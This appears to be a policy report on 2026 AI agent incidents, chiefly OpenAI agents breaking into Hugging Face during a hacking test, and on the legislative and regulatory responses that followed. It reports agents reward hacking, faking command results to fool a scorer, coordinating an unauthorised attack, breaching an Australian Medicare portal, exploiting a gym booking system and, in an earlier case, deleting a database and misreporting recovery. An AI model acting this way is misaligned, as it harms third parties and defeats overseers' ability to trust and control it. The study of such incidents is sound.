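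Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test (quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). Agents also used accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

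The known harm is therefore mostly the cost of investigating, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. The access was much more serious than the harm, because an attacker who wanted to do damage could have used it to try to corrupt the models that many developers download from Hugging Face.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour. The first is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. During training, some agents had cheated by probing the systems around them and earned higher scores for it. The second is persistence on tasks that may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The third is unauthorised communication, which OpenAI thinks came from training in which agents were supposed to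 work together. The fourth is that agents took on one another's goals. When one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because its instructions did not cover that, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI also invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at the company and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

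The outside investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. In July both companies had said the agents wanted to steal its answers, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to calculate any flag within hours of setting up the message board. The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject flags obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

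This account is probably closer to the truth, because the investigators read the agents' written reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from their actions. It is also more worrying, because copying answers spoils one test, but these agents were trying to falsify the records that people use to check what an agent has done. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked command results. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer rather than people. Many agents also recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and went on to consider the goal anyway.

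The investigators disclosed several limits on their work. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, although the investigators said they had disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. The two sides agreed on seven questions, whereas the NTSB does not need an airline's agreement on what to investigate. Six of the questions were close to ones the investigators had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators took no payment. Their scope excluded the training that produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. Because there was far too much material to read by hand, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and they could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them.

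OpenAI says its own preliminary experiments show that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that its production settings can cut attempts to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. These results are more reassuring about customers' use of the models than about testing, because developers will keep switching safeguards off to find out what a model can do.

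### Other companies and other tests

Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done.

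CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. The problem therefore extended beyond OpenAI, although most of these cases had the same cause, a hacking test that was not properly isolated from outside systems.

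OpenAI kept finding more cases as it searched its old records. On 16 September it disclosed six and announced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In October it disclosed four more, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover and disclose them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The October disclosures brought its total to 19 incidents, most of them from May or June.

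### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then went to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and got in without a password. It read internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or other personal information. Like the agents in July, this agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards.

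OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, but it used an inbox for tips from the public, and staff did not notice the email until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The government announced the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI was responsible for most of that delay, including the four weeks between documenting the breach and reporting it.

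### A gym class

Ordinary users' agents can cause similar trouble on a small scale. In August, Australian media reported that a man named Andrew, who works for an AI company, had asked an agent to book a popular morning gym class. He was using OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf, with Claude as the model. The agent found and used a flaw in the gym's booking system to book classes months earlier than the system normally allowed. It then removed another person from a waiting list, which Andrew had not asked it to do, according to Android Authority (2026).

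The harm was trivial, but it came from a customer using a product for its advertised purpose, not from a laboratory or hacking test. Andrew called the incident a warning to use the agent responsibly. In *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, Engadget asked how anyone could have been more responsible, since companies usually suggest using agents to book things.

Android Authority called the case Australia's "first known autonomous cyber attack". The Medicare breach had already happened, but the public didn't know about it.

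### Earlier failures that changed little

Agents had failed before 2026 without much political reaction. In September 2024, OpenAI's safety documentation for its o1 model described an odd result from a hacking test. The program that o1 was supposed to attack had failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system on the test network, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the flag, the secret text it had been asked to find. The incident was confined to OpenAI's test systems. In hindsight it resembles the Davis-Besse reactor fault, a milder precursor to the Three Mile Island accident that few people outside the nuclear field noticed at the time.

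In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly reported that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and the company added safeguards.

Neither case harmed a third party. The o1 incident hurt nobody, and Lemkin had chosen to use the agent and got the data back. So nobody had to ask whether companies should be free to run such systems where they could reach other people's computers.

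A third case did attract political attention. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. A US House committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. But people had directed the attacks, so politicians could treat them as foreign espionage rather than as agents acting on their own. Three cases are too few to show why some failures get noticed, but a clear outside victim or a familiar enemy seems to help.

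### How the failures compare with financial ones

| Event | Loss | Visible victims | Who found it | Time until the public knew | Clear who was responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom, 2002 | Billions of dollars | Shareholders and staff | Its internal auditors | More than a year | Yes, its executives |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Brief; most prices recovered | Investors who sold at the bottom | Everyone trading | Minutes | No, and still disputed |
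| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over $460 million | Its own shareholders | Its staff and other traders | Same day | Yes, the firm |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Repairs and staff time | One company | The victim | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's role | The company, yes; legal liability, no |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | No known loss of personal data | A government agency | OpenAI, in a later review | 97 days | The company, yes |
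| Gym booking, 2026 | A place on a waiting list | One gym user | The agent's user | Not clear | No |

Times for the agent cases are measured from the intrusion. The first unauthorised activity was on 8 May, and the public learned 74 days later what OpenAI's agents had been doing.

The agent failures cost far less than the financial ones. Small losses can still lead to a strong response, as they did after Three Mile Island, but they give few people a personal reason to demand one. The failure of Long-Term Capital Management also frightened experts without costing ordinary savers anything, and Congress passed no law in response.

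Detection may matter more. A trading failure moves prices, so outsiders usually see it at once. An agent can read files on someone else's server without the public noticing. Hugging Face found its intruder and published what it knew, so OpenAI could not decide when the incident became public. OpenAI could decide this in the Medicare case, and the delay was much longer. The number of known incidents therefore depends on how hard developers search their records and how much they disclose. OpenAI has disclosed the most cases, but that doesn't show that its agents behave worst.

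Responsibility is only partly clear. OpenAI accepted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, whereas regulators could not establish responsibility for the Flash Crash for years. But American computer crime law generally requires someone to have intended the unauthorised access, and no person at OpenAI seems to have intended this one. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged the company anyway, and compares the incident with the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experimental program that spread across the early internet. A court convicted its author, Robert Morris, but he had released it on purpose. Schneier also suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. In the gym case, responsibility could fall on Andrew, OpenClaw's developers, Anthropic or the makers of the booking system.

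### A warning shot or a security lapse?

OpenAI calls the July incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". On this view, the incident matters even though it did little harm, because hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated organised themselves, divided up the work and attacked another company, although no person had told them to. More capable agents might do the same with a more harmful aim, or hide it better.

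Others see mostly familiar security problems. Hugging Face described the later stages of the break-in as following a standard pattern. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the package store, and its staff had let the test continue after an alert, weaknesses that a human intruder could also have exploited. The security company Vectra AI wrote that "the attack is not the novel part", and was more interested in what happened to the defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

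OpenAI benefits if the incidents are read as a warning for the whole world, because that spreads the blame and advertises how capable its models are. Vectra sells tools for detecting intrusions, so it benefits if they are read as a security failure. The two readings mostly explain different things, however. Poor security explains how the agents got out, and better barriers would probably have stopped many of these incidents, but it doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out or why so many joined the attack after recognising that it was out of bounds.

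The Medicare breach is the best evidence that the behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests, because that agent had only a research question to answer. The gym booking also supports this, though it rests on one user's account. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence because its models had been told that the systems were simulated. "Warning shot" seems a fair description of the July incident, in the limited sense that it did little harm and made worse failures easier to foresee.

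## How have governments responded to those failures so far?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response to that summer's failures. The main federal response was a voluntary agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September. Members of Congress had also proposed several bills, some much stricter than the one they were discussing in June. But officials had been worried about AI and hacking since April, so some of what followed the July attack would probably have happened anyway.

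### Before July

President Trump began his second term by rescinding President Biden's order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. This hands-off approach began to change after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). Mythos was so good at finding software flaws that security officials and financial regulators feared a new kind of attack on banks. They were reacting to what the model could do, since it had not yet harmed anyone.

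Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI in May but called off the ceremony, reportedly after several technology executives objected. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the order he signed on 2 June as narrower than the May version. The signed order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and rules out reading this as a "mandatory government licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme.

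The order also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). That instruction covers criminals who use an agent as a tool, but it doesn't obviously cover an agent that breaks in without being asked, as happened in July.

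Later in June the government acted much more forcefully. After Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic sold to the public, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help write a common scale for how serious such workarounds are. This enforcement relied on existing law. It took effect faster and hurt a developer more than anything the government is known to have done about the July attack.

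OpenAI said that the government also asked it to delay GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released widely on 9 July after talks about the model's safeguards. By then, agents were preparing the attack on Hugging Face, and some of them ran on Sol. OpenAI had switched the safeguards off for its test, so better safeguards would not have stopped the attack.

### The first two weeks after the disclosure

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. Two days later, House members introduced two bills, and sponsors of both cited the incident.

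One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Its sponsors had written most of it before they heard about the attack. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is a shorter bill based on that draft, and Trahan's office had a summary ready by 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026), Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, still presented the bill as an answer to the attack, which she called "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Kingdon's theory predicts this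 use of an incident to promote an existing proposal.

The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is harder to date. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited both the July attack and the June export controls as reasons for it. In a statement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they complained that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. They probably began work on the bill before 21 July, since two days is very little time to write a bill and find supporters.

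Before the disclosure, Senator Mark Warner had also proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing. Afterwards, he told Reuters that the incident was "precisely why" such testing was needed.

On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), they raised OpenAI's apparent failure to notice and stop its agents during the attack, a problem that most of the proposals did not address directly.

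The White House met the leading developers on 4 August to discuss the review scheme that the June order had called for. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to publish the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about that. The deadline for the scheme had been set two months earlier, so the meeting was not necessarily a response to the rogue agents, although it looked like one.

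### What the bills of July and September would do

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only the largest models reach. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, calls these companies frontier developers. The duties increase with size, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains:

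- Every frontier developer has to publish reports on its models and report safety incidents.
- A developer with $50 million of revenue and $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years also has to publish a safety plan, register with the government and pay for an independent audit every year.
- The very largest also have to hire licensed outside organisations to check their safeguards continuously.

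The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It applies this definition to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it covers models that a company uses only internally. This matters because most of the agents in the July attack ran on an internal model. Peter Wallich, who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most existing AI regulation leaves out internal use and is "fundamentally limited" as a result.

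The Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve the records.

A kill switch would probably not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI could already have stopped its test, but the staff who investigated the 27 June alert decided not to. The government could have ordered a stop only if it had known about the problem, and OpenAI's own managers don't seem to have understood it. The duty to keep records looks more useful, because OpenAI erased the agents' first message board when it rebuilt its package store in early July.

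In September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that use agents. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that these would cover checking what agents do and keeping both tamper-proof logs and an up-to-date list of every agent in use. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

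This bill addresses a different failure from the one in July. A list of agents helps a company that has lost track of its software, but OpenAI knew which agents it was running. A list might have helped more in a case like the gym booking, where a customer gave an agent wide access and little supervision. Several cybersecurity companies, including Palo Alto Networks, support the bill and could expect to sell tools for meeting the standards. A separate bill from Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set up independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

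### The stricter bills of December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were before Congress by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, subject advanced models to evaluation and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who tests the models and when.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
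|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, with two other House members |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval needed before release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government standards |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Through licensing | Yes |
| Republican sponsor | None | None | One |
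| Stage | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |

MONITOR would require a licence to release a model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does, as when it asked OpenAI to hold back Sol. But a release licence alone would not have stopped an attack that happened during testing.

The SAFE AI Act fits the July attack best. Evaluators would test models before internal use and before release, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties such as Hugging Face. The regulator could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The act's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once.

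None of these proposals was close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of September, House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the chances of a strict bill, but President Trump has opposed federal legislation and could veto one.

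Developers have also been lobbying over the text. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could rule out stronger regulation later.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Two weeks earlier, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause had asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. The coalition cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short (ARI, 2026). The White House still chose a voluntary approach. Vice President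 Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026).

The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give oversight staff enough power, and to prevent the models from hacking. They also agreed to outside audits and to reviews by an independent committee of each company's board. These promises address the July failure quite directly. OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' behaviour weeks before the attack, and the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that the company had also ignored employees' security warnings.

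The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, which can act against companies that deceive customers.

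The accord also had no dates at first. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in mid-October. On 3 December the task force published deadlines that the six companies had accepted. By 31 December each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold the board committee's first meeting.

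The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they are voluntary. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that none of them sets a date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who reports in 2028. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so these could differ widely.

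### Is existing law enough?

The day after the accord, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on rogue agents. Hawley argued that an agent is a product and that a company that builds one recklessly should pay for any serious damage it causes. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of the other Republicans there stayed closer to Trump's position and stressed competition with China. Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, saw a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

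Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act that week. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) described the bill as already introduced, while Roll Call called it "upcoming".

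The bill responds to a gap in the federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires proof of intent. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, said in an interview for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not look to that law, as it stands, for a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to can plausibly claim it didn't know. If courts accept that argument, each new incident will make the next one easier to prosecute.

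Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that existing rules on negligence and unfair business practices could already support civil cases. He also proposed strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof that it was careless, for serious injuries and deaths. That rule would not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody was physically hurt. Ohm also wanted Congress to let people sue over cyberattacks by agents under the federal hacking law, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

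Members of a House subcommittee sounded more doubtful about new laws on 2 December. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, noted that laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access already exist and asked where they fall short. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, said the agency can already investigate developers' security under its general power over unfair practices. But he thought it could define a duty to reduce grave risks if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid them. Another witness, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked for mandatory testing, incident reports and independent evaluations, according to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*.

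Burlison's question is fair, but unauthorised access was a poor example because lawyers see the clearest gap there. A third witness, Nicholas Leiserson, gave a different reason to doubt that existing rules are enough. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks, and he complained that the government had still not put it into effect.

Different members ran the two hearings, and the strictest bills appeared in the same week as the second, so the hearings are not evidence that Congress lost interest during the autumn.

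A court may answer part of the question first. A legal advocacy group and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, under California's computer crime law. They argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, Duball reports. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm on its own. But the state's computer crime law, like the federal one, requires someone to have acted "knowingly", so the plaintiffs still have to show what people at OpenAI knew. The alert of 27 June could be important evidence. Anthropic has warned investors of the same kind of risk, writing in its share prospectus that errors by autonomous systems may have "real-world consequences" and that it is unclear which laws apply.

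### California and other states

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation.

The July attack seems to have fallen outside this duty. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts too, but SB 53 sets the threshold for that at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. It is less clear whether the agents' deception had to be reported. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe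 and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. Some of the agents had faked command results, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception, so a regulator could argue that the exception for tests does not apply. But the fakes were so minor that a materially higher risk of catastrophe would be hard to show.

SB 53 therefore requires reports of some disasters after they happen, but not of most near misses, which aviation's reporting system was built to collect. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations, 50 people and $1 billion. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that much of the June draft on which the act is based closely tracked state laws. Unless Congress sets a lower threshold for reports than for catastrophic risk, it would be copying a definition that had just failed to cover a serious incident.

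Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on frontier developers in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reports to 72 hours. Neither state wrote its law in response to an agent failure. Most state legislatures had ended their sessions for the year by July, which left few able to pass a new law before 2027. At the end of September, Duball described state lawmakers as focused on chatbots and automated decisions.

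### Australia, Europe, Britain and China

Australia had moved away from binding AI rules before the Medicare breach, which affected a government website. In 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute instead. By November 2026, two months after the breach became public, Information Age reported that Australia planned a crackdown on AI. Australia is the clearest case of a government changing direction because of an agent failure.

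The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act. Since August 2025, it has required companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice that OpenAI signed that year gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. The act also exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on sale, so it probably doesn't cover most of the agents involved. The Commission would have a stronger case over the agents that ran on Sol.

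Britain relies mainly on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had published no bill by the end of 2025.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require security assessments for some services offered to the public. They don't cover systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so they wouldn't cover an internal test either. Since November 2025, a separate rule has required companies to report significant cyber incidents within hours. The operator of the attacked network must report, whoever or whatever attacked it. This kind of rule better suits a case like Hugging Face, because the victim has more reason to report an attack than the developer whose agents caused it.

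In early September, six weeks after OpenAI's admission, American officials also urged other G20 members to take a hands-off approach to AI regulation, according to Sabin.

### Public opinion

Most Americans wanted rules on AI well before the attack. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, and 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far.

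Lieu and Moran cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut down powerful AI systems. They did so two days after OpenAI's admission, so the interviews may well predate the news. The institute also favours regulation, and few people would tell a pollster they oppose an off switch. In a poll published by the newsletter Transformer in December, voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down.

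These surveys asked different questions, so they cannot show how much the summer's incidents changed people's minds. They do suggest that public opposition was not the reason Congress did not act. Support for regulation was already so broad in 2025 that an incident could add little to it, though it could still make more voters treat AI as a priority.

### Which responses did the incidents cause?

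| Response | Instrument | Binding on developers? | Failure it addresses | Already under way before 21 July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Presidential order | No | Release of models that help people hack | Yes |
| June export controls | Enforcement under old law | Yes, for two weeks | Weak safeguards on a public model | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed statute | Not passed | Risks that developers do not disclose | Yes |
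| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed statute | Not passed | No clear power to stop a model | Probably |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed statute, leading to mostly voluntary standards | Not passed | Agents that their users cannot track | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | No | Weak controls inside developers | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposed statute | Not passed | Unclear liability for hacking by agents | No |
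| OpenAI class action | Private lawsuit under old law | Only if the plaintiffs win | Harm from the July attack | No |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed statute | Not passed | Release of dangerous models | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft statute | Not passed | Unsafe internal use and release | No |

The last column shows timing, which is only weak evidence that the incidents caused a response. A proposal that appeared after July may owe more to Mythos, to the cases other companies disclosed in August and September, or to the November elections. The liability bill has the clearest link to the incidents, because its sponsors wrote it to deal with agents that hack without instructions. The accord is also hard to explain without the incidents, since the same administration had spent the spring narrowing a voluntary order.

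The incidents may have had more effect on what Congress was willing to consider than on what it passed. The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. By July the FRONTIER Act would have blocked only state rules on transparency, audits and reporting, but its sponsors had made that change before OpenAI's admission. In December none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws, a change that Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift may also have made a law harder to pass. Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, was still in talks with Trahan but had not put his name to the new version.

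## Would an industry-run AI regulator be captured?

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration considered letting an industry-funded body do much of the regulation of frontier AI. The proposed body was modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that brokerage firms have to join before they can trade securities, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. It has more than 3,000 member firms, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

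FINRA writes rules for brokers, including how they treat customers, supervise staff and keep records. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA's examiners inspect members, and it can fine, suspend or permanently bar those that break the rules. Members can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules and bring its own cases.

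FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

### The plan of July 2026

Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026. Google took up the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published his own version.

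In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that developers share their most capable models with the new body for up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for agents that deceive people or try to get around safeguards. The reviews would be voluntary until the body had shown that its tests worked. After that, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the funding. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger grew.

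On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped to develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. The report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), traced the plan to AI companies, which disliked the improvised restrictions of June, and Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted hacking. OpenAI did not admit its part in the Hugging Face attack until 21 July, so that admission can't have prompted the plan.

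The idea quickly won powerful supporters. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, saw merit in it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured something stronger, a federal agency that from its first day could block a model's release.

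The administration drafted an executive order, but by late August it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later the White House announced its voluntary accord, which leaves policing to the companies, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out. So a ready-made proposal was not adopted, even though it had rich backers and an incident to justify it.

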